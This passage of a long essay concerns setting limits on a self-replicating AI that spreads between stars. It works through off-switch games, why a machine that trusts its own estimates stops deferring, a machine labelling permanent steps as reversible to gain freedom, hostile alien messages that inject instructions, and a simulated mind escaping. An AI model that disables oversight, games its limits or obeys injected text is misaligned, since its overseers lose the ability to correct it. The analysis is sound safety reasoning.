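Relying on humans to add aliens later is also risky. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would happily hurt artificial beings for their own benefit. Its proposed safeguard is to accept or reject the result based on the extrapolated wishes of the AI's builders. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again without the wishes of any part of humanity that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power. The makers of an expanding AI could apply the same filter to anyone who would ignore the welfare of aliens. But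 they would then be deciding one of the most important questions themselves, which CEV was meant to avoid.

### Norms shared among civilizations

Both of those sources are human. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, proposes looking further. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. There is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate on the largest scale. They might be ancient civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. An infinite universe would almost guarantee some of these.
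2. Some regions may lie outside the host's direct control, perhaps including ours.
3. The host may still care what happens there.
4. It may influence those regions indirectly, by predicting how their inhabitants behave and treating the things they care about elsewhere accordingly.
5. Its members may share norms, much as countries share the Geneva Conventions, because advanced societies come to want similar things or because they coordinate.
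6. We would then have reasons to respect those norms. Some are prudent, since the host is powerful. Others are moral, like a guest's reasons to follow the rules of the house.
7. We should therefore build any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the norms and cooperates with others.

If this is right, the machine in Case B should ask what both humans and older civilizations would think of releasing the microbe. Bostrom adds that if morality is objective, there is little reason to expect one young species to know more about it than beings who know more about almost everything else.

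A critic writing in early 2026 found five assumptions in the argument, each resting on the one before: that advanced minds are rational in some useful sense, that some of them can coordinate across enormous distances, that they have stable preferences about the universe as a whole, that those preferences give others a reason to comply, and that a superintelligent AI could discover those preferences. Even if each assumption is 80% likely given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%.

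The critic doubts several of these assumptions. Advanced civilizations might be dormant, absorbed in their own affairs or indifferent to everyone else, in which case the few that make rules have a weak claim to speak for the rest. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it, that is domination, and others have a prudent reason to obey but perhaps no moral one. Octopuses solve the problems of their environment well without anything like human moral argument, and alien engineers might do the same. The last assumption looks weakest for a machine that has to act, because it may not be able to tell by reasoning alone whether a host exists.

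The critic suggests some norms that very different civilizations might share, such as keeping accurate beliefs, giving some weight to every being that can be harmed, preventing extreme suffering, cooperating, and preferring reversible steps. Under such norms, newcomers might leave living moons alone. This is sensible, but a careful person could write the same list without the idea of a cosmic host.

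Bostrom suggests that people who can't yet tell what the norms are should keep their options open until they can. So for now the theory mostly supports caution. Makers could let the machine treat possible cosmic norms as an extra reason to hold back, but they shouldn't let it treat those norms as permission, because a machine that could justify destroying something by citing the wishes of unseen civilizations could justify almost anything.

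### Language models as cosmic citizens

The same critic tested whether a written set of principles could turn existing language models into cosmic citizens. Six AI delegates, including a Kantian, a utilitarian, a Buddhist and a spokesperson for the cosmic host, proposed amendments to a short constitution for an AI. Another model merged their amendments into two versions, one assuming a 10% chance that the host exists and one assuming 90%. The critic then gave several models 30 moral dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. Each dilemma had three possible answers: one favoured human welfare, one reducing suffering and one the host.

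OpenAI's GPT-5.1 usually chose to reduce suffering, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer and chose the host's answer more often under the 90% constitution. In a separate test, two copies of one model discussed Bostrom's paper for about 20 rounds. Claude 3 Opus drifted into blissful spiritual talk, noticed this, and went back to analysis, while newer models didn't drift.

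These are early results, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The models were probably trained on many stories like the dilemmas, so they may have been repeating familiar endings. But if the pattern holds, a machine's choice in Case B could depend on which company trained it, regardless of its instructions. A model that is easy to steer isn't clearly safer, because it would follow a bad constitution just as readily.

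### Why an uncertain machine would ask

Whichever values the makers choose, they will want the machine to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would want that too. A robot has a plan worth $U$ to a human, but it isn't sure what $U$ is. It can carry out the plan at once, drop it and get 0, or propose it and let the human say no. A human who always judges correctly vetoes the plan exactly when $U$ is negative, so proposing it is worth $E[\max(U, 0)]$. Deciding alone is worth only the better of the two averages, and

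$$E[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(E[U], 0).$$

In the cure example, asking is worth 6 more than acting alone. That equals the quasi-option value of waiting, because an overseer who is always right is as good as a perfect test. The machine has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it isn't obedient by nature, as long as its goal is to do what the human wants and it is unsure what that is.

Real overseers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. They suppose that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage of asking is then

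$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how much more likely the human is to approve a plan as it gets better, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. If the robot is certain of $U$, the first term is zero, so it will defer only to someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar result with a different model. But a robot that is too uncertain is useless, because it can't tell which plans are worth proposing.

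Their model has no cost of delay, but it is easy to add one. Suppose the machine thinks its plan will succeed with probability $p$, gaining $G$, and otherwise fail, losing $L$. The overseer judges correctly with probability $r$, and the delay costs $D$. Asking beats acting when

$$r(1 - p)L > (1 - r)pG + D.$$

The left side is the harm that the overseer is expected to prevent. The right side is the good that the overseer is expected to block by mistake, plus the cost of waiting. With the cure's figures of $G = 10$ and $L = 20$, the machine would act without asking once its confidence in the plan passed these levels:

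| Overseer is right | No delay cost | Delay costs 1 | Delay costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always asks | 95% | 75% |
| 90% of the time | 95% | 89% | 68% |
| 70% of the time | 82% | 76% | Never asks |

In Case B, if the disease would die out before Earth could answer, the machine gains nothing by asking. With a 70% chance of success, releasing the microbe is still worth more than doing nothing, so the machine would release it.

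The game also assumes that the overseer is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An expanding AI has such a source, since it can learn far more from the inhabitants' fields than from Earth. Uncertainty alone therefore won't keep it deferring to its overseer for long.

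### Why its own estimate can't settle the matter

Every number in that calculation comes from the machine. Suppose its values are slightly wrong, so that it is 99% sure of plans that are really good only half the time. If the overseer is 90% reliable and waiting subtracts 1, the machine calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and asking 7.9, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth −5 and asking +2.5. Checking the arithmetic again wouldn't help, because the arithmetic is correct.

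The same flaw would make the machine underrate its overseer. A perfect overseer would veto half of these plans. Because the machine would be almost certain that each plan was good, it would count nearly every veto as a mistake and conclude that the overseer did no better than chance. A machine that had kept some doubt about its values would instead treat the vetoes as evidence that those values were wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of a machine with a mistaken model to later work.

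So a machine with bad values is most likely to stop deferring when deferring matters most. The makers should use the inequality before launch to decide which choices the machine may make alone. They shouldn't let the machine recalculate those limits when it is about to act.

### The same mistake everywhere

Copies of one machine share the same moral blind spots, while human officials in neighboring towns may have different ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the makers got a value so wrong that the machine destroys living worlds it ought to protect, perhaps because it gives no weight to creatures that don't feel pain as humans do. If one star system in a million has life, the galaxy has about 400,000 living worlds.

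If each copy had an independent 1% risk, the machines would destroy about 4,000 of those worlds. Because the copies share their values, they have a 99% chance of destroying none and a 1% chance of destroying all 400,000. The average loss is the same, so the two cases are equally bad if we only count worlds. But the shared error is worse, because losing 4,000 worlds would leave 396,000 others, and people might learn from the losses what had gone wrong. If the machines destroyed them all, nobody could study or restore any of that life.

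Identical copies do have advantages. People can study one at home to learn how the others will behave, and a single correction fixes every copy it can reach.

The makers could send out ten families of machines with different values. If each family had a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, they would almost certainly not all go wrong. But the chance that at least one would is almost 10%, and that one could overrun worlds the others were protecting. It would be safer to build the variety into each machine, so that three judges, each built by a different team, would have to agree before any irreversible step. If each judge wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans, and their errors are independent, all three will approve only one harmful plan in a million.

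The judges won't be fully independent. If the three also have a 0.5% chance of sharing an error, the chance of a wrong approval is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times higher than if they were independent. Judges trained on human writing would all miss whatever humans have always overlooked, and adding a fourth wouldn't help. Three judges are still worth having because they halve the risk of relying on one, but they don't make the machine safe to trust with everything.

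### How well can anyone check its values today?

AI companies already try to show that their models don't have harmful aims that nobody intended, a problem known as misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The limitations it lists include that this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

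The independent evaluator METR reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but did neither.

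The main reason for that reassurance wouldn't apply to an expanding AI. It has to be capable enough to build factories from asteroids and outlast civilizations, so nobody could call it safe because it was weak. It would also face situations that no test had covered. Testers can simulate an alien society, but they can't check how a machine's behaviour changes over a thousand years alone with a real one. Methods may improve a great deal before anyone can launch such a machine. If they don't, the makers should plan for the possibility that its values are wrong in some way nobody has found.

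### Discretion for what can be undone

The makers don't have to choose between full discretion and none. They can give the machine more freedom where its mistakes can be corrected:

| What the step would change | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the machine couldn't put right within a century | The machine alone | Moving an orbiter, pausing a mine, enlarging a reserve |
| Something that it could undo only slowly or at great cost | The machine and one separate judge, with a report home | Building industry in an empty system that it would later hand over |
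| A small, contained part of a living world, permanently | People, if they can answer in time; otherwise the machine, if all three judges agree | Drilling one hole in the moon's ice, trying the cure on one island |
| A whole living world or society, permanently | People only, apart from the standing permission for rescues | Dismantling the moon, releasing the microbe everywhere |

If the shared values turn out to be wrong, the first two rows limit the damage to what someone can still repair. Removing the power source from the ice falls in the third row, so the machine wouldn't have to wait for Earth while the source melted through.

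A machine that wanted more freedom could describe a permanent step as reversible. The makers should therefore define the rows by physical facts. Releasing anything that can reproduce, for example, should count as permanent unless it needs a nutrient that only the machine supplies. The machine could always move a step to a stricter row, but never to a looser one.

People could give the machine more discretion as they learn how well it chooses. Within 500 light-years of Earth, where answers arrive within 1,000 years, it could record what it would do, then wait for the answer from home. If 3,000 comparisons found no serious error, people could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below one in 1,000. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would supply enough cases, about 12,000 among the 1.2 million systems in that region. But only about one of the 1.2 million systems would have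 life, and probably none would have a society. The record might justify more freedom over ambiguous moons like the one in Case A, but it would provide almost no evidence about how well the machine would choose in Case B.

Under these rules, the machine in Case B could try the cure on one island if its judges agreed, using a microbe that can't survive elsewhere. The islanders would bear a risk they hadn't agreed to. Even if the trial worked, the machine couldn't treat everyone else, because saving that many children would permanently change the whole society. The deaths of untreated children would also be permanent, but the rule favours holding back because the society has survived the disease so far, whereas a mistake that ruined its harvests could end it.

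Makers who can't accept those deaths should decide before launch that a successful trial is enough to allow treatment, and add that to the standing permissions. They would then be responsible for the choice, and people could argue about it while it could still be changed.

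## What if it meets another expanding civilization?

The civilization in Case C may be as strong as the machine or far stronger. Unlike the microbes in Case A and the society in Case B, it can resist and retaliate. It is also likely to be an AI. Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that AI on Earth will probably outgrow human intelligence and may one day spread across the galaxy, and that other civilizations will follow the same path if nothing about ours is special.

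The two civilizations will meet through their machines, perhaps a billion light-years from home, and each machine will be following instructions that its makers can't change in time. The makers therefore need a default that works no matter which default the other side chose.

### Will it meet anyone?

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when expanding civilizations meet. Its model covers "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they control, keep civilizations like ours from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them.

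The model is meant to explain why humanity appeared so early. Suppose advanced life requires $n$ hard steps, each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes them all within a time $T$ is then proportional to $T^n$. If $n$ is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues propose that we are early because grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and life that evolves in unclaimed space has to do so before then.

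They estimate the model's three parameters from evidence:

- The power $n$ comes from the timing of major events in Earth's history. Their middle value is 6, and they consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.
- The timescale $k$ sets how soon grabby civilizations appear. They estimate it by assuming that humanity might become one and that our date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a typical starting date.
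- The expansion speed $s$ comes from the empty sky. If aliens expanded slowly, we would probably see huge regions that they had altered. If they expand at close to the speed of light, most of those near enough to see would already have arrived, and we wouldn't be here to look. Because we see no such regions, Hanson and colleagues conclude that aliens expand at more than half the speed of light.

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Ours would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If civilizations expand at three-quarters of light speed and $n$ is 12, there is a 1% chance of a meeting within six million years. Barlow's probes would advance only about 18 million light-years in two billion years, so the aliens would have to come to them. The model does not predict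 whether civilizations will fight or keep peaceful borders when they meet.

Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, found that whether we should expect our descendants to meet grabby civilizations depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains weight in proportion to how many observers in our position it predicts, which makes it almost certain that there are grabby civilizations to meet. The self-sampling assumption treats us as picked at random from the observers who actually exist, so a hypothesis gains weight if it makes our position typical. Under this assumption, Cook gets about 85% confidence that there are none to meet. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption too, but reach the opposite conclusion.

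Hanson and Cook disagree mainly about planets around long-lived stars. If such planets can't support advanced life, our date isn't surprising, and we don't need a deadline to explain it. If they certainly can, Cook also calculates that grabby civilizations probably exist. In Overcoming Bias' *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson objects that Cook started from a typical planet lifetime of about 10 billion years, when the actual median is 5,000 billion. Cook replied that the deadline effect is real but weak. In one simplified calculation, a scenario with about 5,200 grabby civilizations was 10,000 times worse at predicting what we observe than a scenario with fewer than one such civilization.

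Astronomers may find out before launch whether small, long-lived stars have habitable planets, but they can't settle which assumption about observers is right. The makers don't need to know, because even Cook's sceptical figure leaves a 15% chance that there is somebody to meet, and including instructions for a meeting takes almost no effort.

### How much warning it gets

If the other civilization visibly alters its galaxies, the machine will see it long before they meet. Suppose the civilization started 500 million light-years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light. When the light from its first changes reaches the machine, its frontier is still 50 million light-years away and will take about 56 million years to arrive.

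The machine may have far less warning if the other side leaves few traces. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* points out that seeing no frontier is only weak evidence that nobody is expanding. In Case C, the machine has only 13 months.

Even 56 million years allows for very little conversation. If the machine stays where it is while a frontier approaches at a fraction $v$ of light speed, each question and answer divides the distance between them by

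$$\frac{1+v}{1-v},$$

which is 19 at 90% of light speed. If the machine keeps advancing at the same speed as the other side, each exchange divides the distance by $19^2$, or 361. Starting from 50 million light-years, a machine that stops can complete about six exchanges before the frontier is one light-year away, and a machine that keeps going can complete three. (This ignores the expansion of the universe.)

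### What it could do at the frontier

| Default | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at first detection | Leaves more time to talk, and doesn't look like an attack | The other side may take all the space between them |
| Stop where the frontiers meet | Needs no shared language | Leaves two strangers within easy reach of each other |
| Negotiate a border | Each side can get what it values most | Neither side can easily check the other's promises |
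| Share or merge aims | Each side protects what the other cares about | A full merger may be irreversible |
| Hide | Avoids a fight with a hostile neighbour | Useless once the neighbour has seen the machine |
| Strike first | Might remove a threat | Might start a war that nobody wanted |

Stopping at first detection works like a local halt, since the machine stops only in the direction of the other civilization. In the example, it gives up the 25 million light-years it would otherwise have settled before the frontiers met. The halt also needs an end condition, because the light the machine detected is 500 million years old and the other civilization may since have stopped expanding or died out.

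If the machine continues until the frontiers meet, it should divide the territory by whole galaxies, because the distance between them gives a defender more warning of an attack. A craft travelling at 99% of light speed arrives soon after the light from its own launch, so a defender ten light-years away gets 37 days' warning. Large galaxies are commonly separated by a million light-years or more, which would give the defender about 10,000 years or more.

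A negotiated border could suit both sides better than a line drawn where they happened to meet. One might want starlight and the other black holes, and either might give something up to keep a living world untouched. They could also adopt some of each other's aims without giving up territory, such as by agreeing that neither will create beings that suffer. Merging all their goals into a single set would be a much bigger step. The machine shouldn't have permission to merge its goals this way, because its makers might regard the result as a catastrophe, and nobody could undo it once the new goals had spread to other copies.

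Hiding is difficult for anything that has been expanding for a billion years. Reiss suggests that a fast-moving vessel could protect itself by following an unpredictable path, but a settled galaxy can't do that. The mandate not to reveal Earth's location also fails at this scale, because anyone who can see the shape of the frontier can work out where its centre is.

### Why two rational machines might fight

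War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so rational opponents should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to find one.

Suppose our machine and another dispute 100 galaxies. Ours has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would cause each side damage worth 10 galaxies. Fighting is then worth, on average, 60 − 10 = 50 galaxies to ours and 40 − 10 = 30 to the other. Any border that gives ours between 50 and 70 galaxies is better for both than war.

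Fearon's first explanation for war is private information. If each side believes it would win with probability 0.8, each expects 70 galaxies from fighting, and no border can give them both that much. They could correct the mistake by comparing their strengths, but each has a reason to bluff. In 1904 the Russians were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked immediately. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its forces were, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

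Distance makes it harder for each side to judge the other's intentions. If they are in galaxies a million light-years apart, each sees the other as it was at least a million years ago, and an answer to any question takes at least two million years. Fearon notes that a message convinces an opponent only if a bluffer would be reluctant to send it. States often send such a message by mobilising troops, which can itself start a war. An expanding AI could instead withdraw from a few disputed galaxies, which a side preparing to attack would be reluctant to do.

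The second explanation is that neither side can bind itself to a deal. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats and then punishing it, works only if the victim survives to retaliate.

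Let $p_f$ be our machine's chance of winning if it attacks first, $p_s$ its chance if the other side does, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ the damage to each side as a share of the disputed territory. No border is safe from both sides when

$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B.$$

If $p_f$ is 0.75, $p_s$ is 0.45 and the damage is 0.1 each, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.2. Our machine expects 65 galaxies if it strikes first, and the other expects 45 if it does. That adds up to 110, but there are only 100 to share. If the damage were 0.2 each, any border that gave our machine between 55 and 65 galaxies would hold.

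Signal delay raises $p_f$, since a fast attack arrives soon after the first sign of it. It also lets one side break an agreement long before the other finds out. Either side may also become much stronger over the next million years. It can promise not to take advantage of this, but nothing will force it to keep the promise, so a side that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight now.

Fearon's third explanation for war is that the stakes may be indivisible, though he finds it less convincing because states can usually compensate each other or take turns. Galaxies are easy to divide. A machine that refuses to let anyone use a living world can't compromise on that, but it can offer lifeless systems in exchange.

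### When restraint survives

The makers can compare three policies with a small table of payoffs. Each cell lists our machine's payoff first and the other side's second. Peace is worth 3 to each side, war is worth 1 to each, and a side that attacks a neighbour who doesn't resist gets 4 and leaves the neighbour with 0.

| Our machine | Other side never fights | Other side fights only if attacked | Other side attacks |
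|---|---|---|---|
| Never fights | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Fights only if attacked | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If our machine never fights, a selfish neighbour does best by attacking, which gets it 4 instead of the 3 it would get from peace. If our machine fights when attacked, attacking gets the neighbour only 1, so it does better to keep the peace. When both sides follow this policy, neither gains by changing it alone, but the same is true when both sides attack. The makers therefore can't guarantee peace, but they can avoid giving a neighbour a reason to break it.

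All this assumes that the victim is still able to fight back. Let $q$ be the chance that a surprise attack leaves it unable to. Attacking is then worth

$$4q + 1(1 - q) = 1 + 3q,$$

which is more than 3 only if $q$ is above two-thirds. With these payoffs, restraint is stable as long as the victim has at least a one-in-three chance of being able to answer.

### Attack and defence between the stars

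*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) applies the Cold War idea of deterrence to civilizations around different stars. A planet is an easy target. One tonne of spacecraft at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 gigatons of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might spot a large probe heading for Earth at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

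An expanding civilization is much harder to destroy. If an attacker fires at 1,000 systems at once and has a 99% chance of disabling each, its chance of disabling them all is about 1 in 23,000. The attacker would also be aiming at places where the defender's factories stood years or millennia earlier. Against a civilization with a million galaxies, $q$ is close to zero unless the attacker has a weapon that nobody on Earth has thought of. But if the civilization lives on one planet, $q$ could easily be above two-thirds.

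Korhonen therefore expects civilizations with only one or a few worlds to be the most nervous, and thinks the mere ability to travel between stars might look like a threat to them. In 1954 an American military study group proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious danger. Fear of retaliation was a major reason neither side ever started one. An expanding AI is in a much safer position than the United States was, so it has less reason to strike first.

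The AI has reason to keep its craft from looking like missiles. It should aim them to miss any planet that might have inhabitants, and they should brake early, where others can see the braking.

The machine can also take its time before fighting back. Korhonen points out that flights between stars take decades or centuries, so a defender doesn't need weapons that can fire within minutes. It has time to check whether an explosion was an attack or an accident, and so avoid starting a war by mistake. If it was an attack, the machine should destroy the attacking craft and the factories that built them, but not inhabited worlds. That is enough to deter an attacker as long as it makes attacking worth less than peace. Another reason to avoid war is that it would endanger the living worlds inside the machine's own reserves, which can't be moved.

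### The dark forest

The best-known argument for striking first comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares civilizations to armed hunters creeping through a wood at night. Naudé identifies two premises, that nobody can be sure of another civilization's intentions and that a civilization that is weak today may suddenly overtake everyone in technology. Liu's civilizations therefore stay silent and attack any others they find.

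Reiss illustrates the second premise with a ship approaching Earth at very nearly the speed of light. People aboard could watch humanity go from hunting and gathering to the Voyager probes in less than a year of their own time.

The conclusion still doesn't follow from the premises. In Naudé's illustrative game, a strike always destroys its target, the striker loses nothing, and a friendly reply is worth no more than silence. Striking is the best move because the payoffs leave out retaliation and any benefit from peace. Korhonen adds that a civilization too strong to fear retaliation has little to gain from destroying anyone. An attack would therefore be worthwhile only against a civilization that might retaliate.

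A hidden third party may also be watching, and it might attack whoever strikes first or help whoever doesn't. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen earlier treatments of the decision and found that ten assume the players know exactly who is there. In Dam's model, no player can ever be certain of that.

Dam works through the case that most favours a strike, in which the neighbour is certain to keep attacking. Over three time steps, with nobody else around, striking gives an expected survival of 2.63 steps and doing nothing gives 1.91. If there may be hidden parties, striking is sure to remain the better choice, whatever else the player believes about them, only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5%. With 200 further steps instead of two, that limit falls to 3.9%. An expanding AI that hopes to last for billions of years can't be confident that the chance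 is that low.

This doesn't prove that restraint is right. Above the limit, whether striking is worse depends on what the player believes about the hidden parties. When a player assumes nothing about them, Dam finds a limit below one-half for every option, including cooperation. The limit for cooperation can approach 100%, but only if the player knows its neighbour completely and expects no help from anyone else. Dam also makes an exception for a player who knows that every option but one would destroy it, but a machine spread across many galaxies is very unlikely to be in that position.

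### Can the machine prove the other side safe?

Two machines might hope to solve the commitment problem by exchanging their programs, so that each could check what the other would do. If Hein and Baxter are right about Löb's theorem, this can't work when one machine is much more intelligent than the other. The theorem concerns any formal system $T$ that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write $\Box X$ for "$T$ can prove $X$". The theorem is then

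$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box X \rightarrow X), \text{ then } T \vdash X,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". In words, $T$ can prove "if $X$ has a proof, then $X$ is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. A consistent system therefore can't show that all its own proofs are trustworthy.

Hein and Baxter let $X$ be "the alien program is safe" and conclude that a weaker AI can never prove it. This doesn't follow from Löb's theorem, which limits what $T$ can prove about its own reliability but leaves open whether $T$ can prove $X$ by examining the program. If an alien superintelligence sent a program that listed the prime numbers below 100 and then stopped, a very simple checker could confirm that it did nothing else. Hein and Baxter's argument rests mainly on a separate assumption, not derived from Löb's theorem, that the checker must be at least as powerful as the program it checks.

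Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. The same is true of whether it will ever do some forbidden thing. This rules out a universal safety test, but a machine may still be able to check a particular program, especially one written to be easy to check. A stronger AI could even supply a proof of safety for a weaker one to check, since checking a proof line by line is much easier than finding one.

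In practice, the machine can't confirm that the aliens run the program they sent, and it would need a precise definition of "safe" that covered everything a superior mind might do. These problems, rather than the theorem, are why Hein and Baxter are right to advise against relying on a proof of safety.

They also argue that two such minds are very unlikely to cooperate when they meet, because they are unlikely to share goals. But in the dispute over 100 galaxies, both sides gain by agreeing on a border even though each wants all of them.

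### Messages that carry code

The other civilization may first send a message. Naudé describes how the message could contain a program that takes over any computer that runs it, or instructions for a useful-looking device that is really a bomb.

The machine should never run a program that arrives in a message or build a device that the message describes. It should store the signal as plain data and study it on a computer with no link to its factories or transmitters. It can warn Earth and its other copies by describing the signal, but it shouldn't forward the raw signal, because the recipients might be less careful.

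Reading alien messages can be dangerous even if the machine runs no code from them. Today's language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in documents they were only asked to summarise, and a superior mind might find words that change the machine's goals. The makers could have a simple program read incoming messages first and pass on only a few kinds of content, such as coordinates, dates, offers, acceptances and refusals. The two sides could still agree on a border, but they couldn't discuss philosophy, so the machine would miss much of what the aliens could teach it.

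The machine could also endanger itself by simulating its neighbour in too much detail. A complete simulation of a hostile superintelligence would itself be a hostile superintelligence, running on the machine's own computers. It might escape, or threaten something terrible unless the machine changed its goals. If the simulated mind could suffer, running it might also be cruel. An AI that stays on Earth can avoid these risks by not thinking about distant superintelligences, because it doesn't need to think about them to do its work.

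A machine at the frontier has to predict what its neighbour will do, but it could restrict itself to simple models of what it has observed, such as how fast the neighbour expands, how much industry it has, and how it responded to earlier signals. The machine should also ignore any threat that exists only in its own simulations.

### What the makers can settle before launch

The makers can fix the machine's first moves in advance:

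1. On seeing another expanding civilization, stop advancing towards it, warn Earth and the other copies, and continue elsewhere.
2. Send a simple signal that proposes a border along the gaps between galaxies.
3. If there is no answer, resume settlement up to the galaxies that the other side is about to reach, and leave a gap.
4. Never strike first. If attacked, confirm the attack and then destroy only the forces responsible.
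5. Keep enough factories dispersed that no surprise attack could disable them all.

If the other frontier is only ten light-years away, the machine may not have time to get a reply. In that case, it should skip to the third step and stop where it is.

These rules might influence civilizations that the machine never contacts. If distant makers reason much as we do, our decision on whether to strike first is evidence of what they will decide. Cook uses decision theories that take such connections into account. Nobody knows how similar their reasoning is to ours, so this is only a weak additional reason for restraint, like the possible cosmic norms.

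The makers also have to decide what the machine may promise. In Case C, Earth could eventually approve or reject a treaty, but its answer would take more than two billion years. A provisional agreement would be permanent in practice, so people would have to approve the limits of any such agreement before launch.

The machine should promise only what it can deliver. It can commit itself and the copies that will hear from it in time. Each promise should name a starting date late enough for the news to reach those copies. The machine can't promise that nobody on Earth will launch a rival expedition, because no government or company has the authority to promise that for everyone else. The state that launches the machine can bind only its own machines. A broader agreement would need a representative body of the kind the SETI declaration calls for, which doesn't exist yet.

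As an interim rule, the makers could let the machine give up unsettled galaxies in exchange for peace, but not the Milky Way or the freedom or lives of anyone who came from Earth. It should tell the other side about these limits at the start. The other machine probably can't speak for its makers either, so any treaty should still work if later machines arrive from both home worlds and refuse to recognise it. Even then, wide gaps between the territories would give each side thousands of years of warning.

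## Would the rule still hold after thousands of generations of copying?

A treaty, a reserve or a ban on drilling only works if the machine's remote descendants still follow it. Barlow's 1,000 generations assume hops of up to 100 light-years. If the machines stop more often, in hops of ten light-years, crossing the galaxy takes

$$\frac{100{,}000}{10} = 10{,}000 \text{ generations.}$$

With 1,000 years of flight and 1,000 years of building in each generation, that is about 20 million years.

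The rule could fail in three ways over thousands of generations. Copying errors could corrupt its text. The text could survive but no longer fit the circumstances, so that a machine obeys it and still destroys what the makers meant to protect. Or a machine could understand the rule and find a way around it.

### Keeping the text intact

Suppose the rule takes up ten million bits, about as much as a long book, and radiation flips one bit in 100 billion each day. An unprotected file would pick up an error about every 27 years. By the time it reached the far side of the galaxy, about 7% of its bits would be wrong.

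The usual remedy is for the machine to store several copies of the file, compare them once a day, and reset every bit to the value most copies have. With five copies, it loses a bit only if that bit flips in three of them on the same day. The chance of that is about $10 \times (10^{-11})^3 = 10^{-32}$ per bit per day.

| Copies stored | Wrong bits expected in one machine after 20 million years | Wrong bits expected in 400 billion machines |
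|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 700,000 | About 280 million billion |
| 3 | 0.00002 | About 9 million |
| 5 | Less than a trillionth | 0.0003 |

These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the machine should keep them far enough apart that one accident can't damage them all.

A checksum can detect copying errors that redundancy fails to correct. It is a short number computed from the whole file, and a good one changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in $10^{77}$ of passing as the original. Each factory should run this check on a new machine before letting it leave. Five copies of a book and a checksum add almost nothing to the mass of a machine that weighs ten million tonnes.

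In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values in digital form and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years. This is known as value lock-in. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent being would interrupt such an institution.

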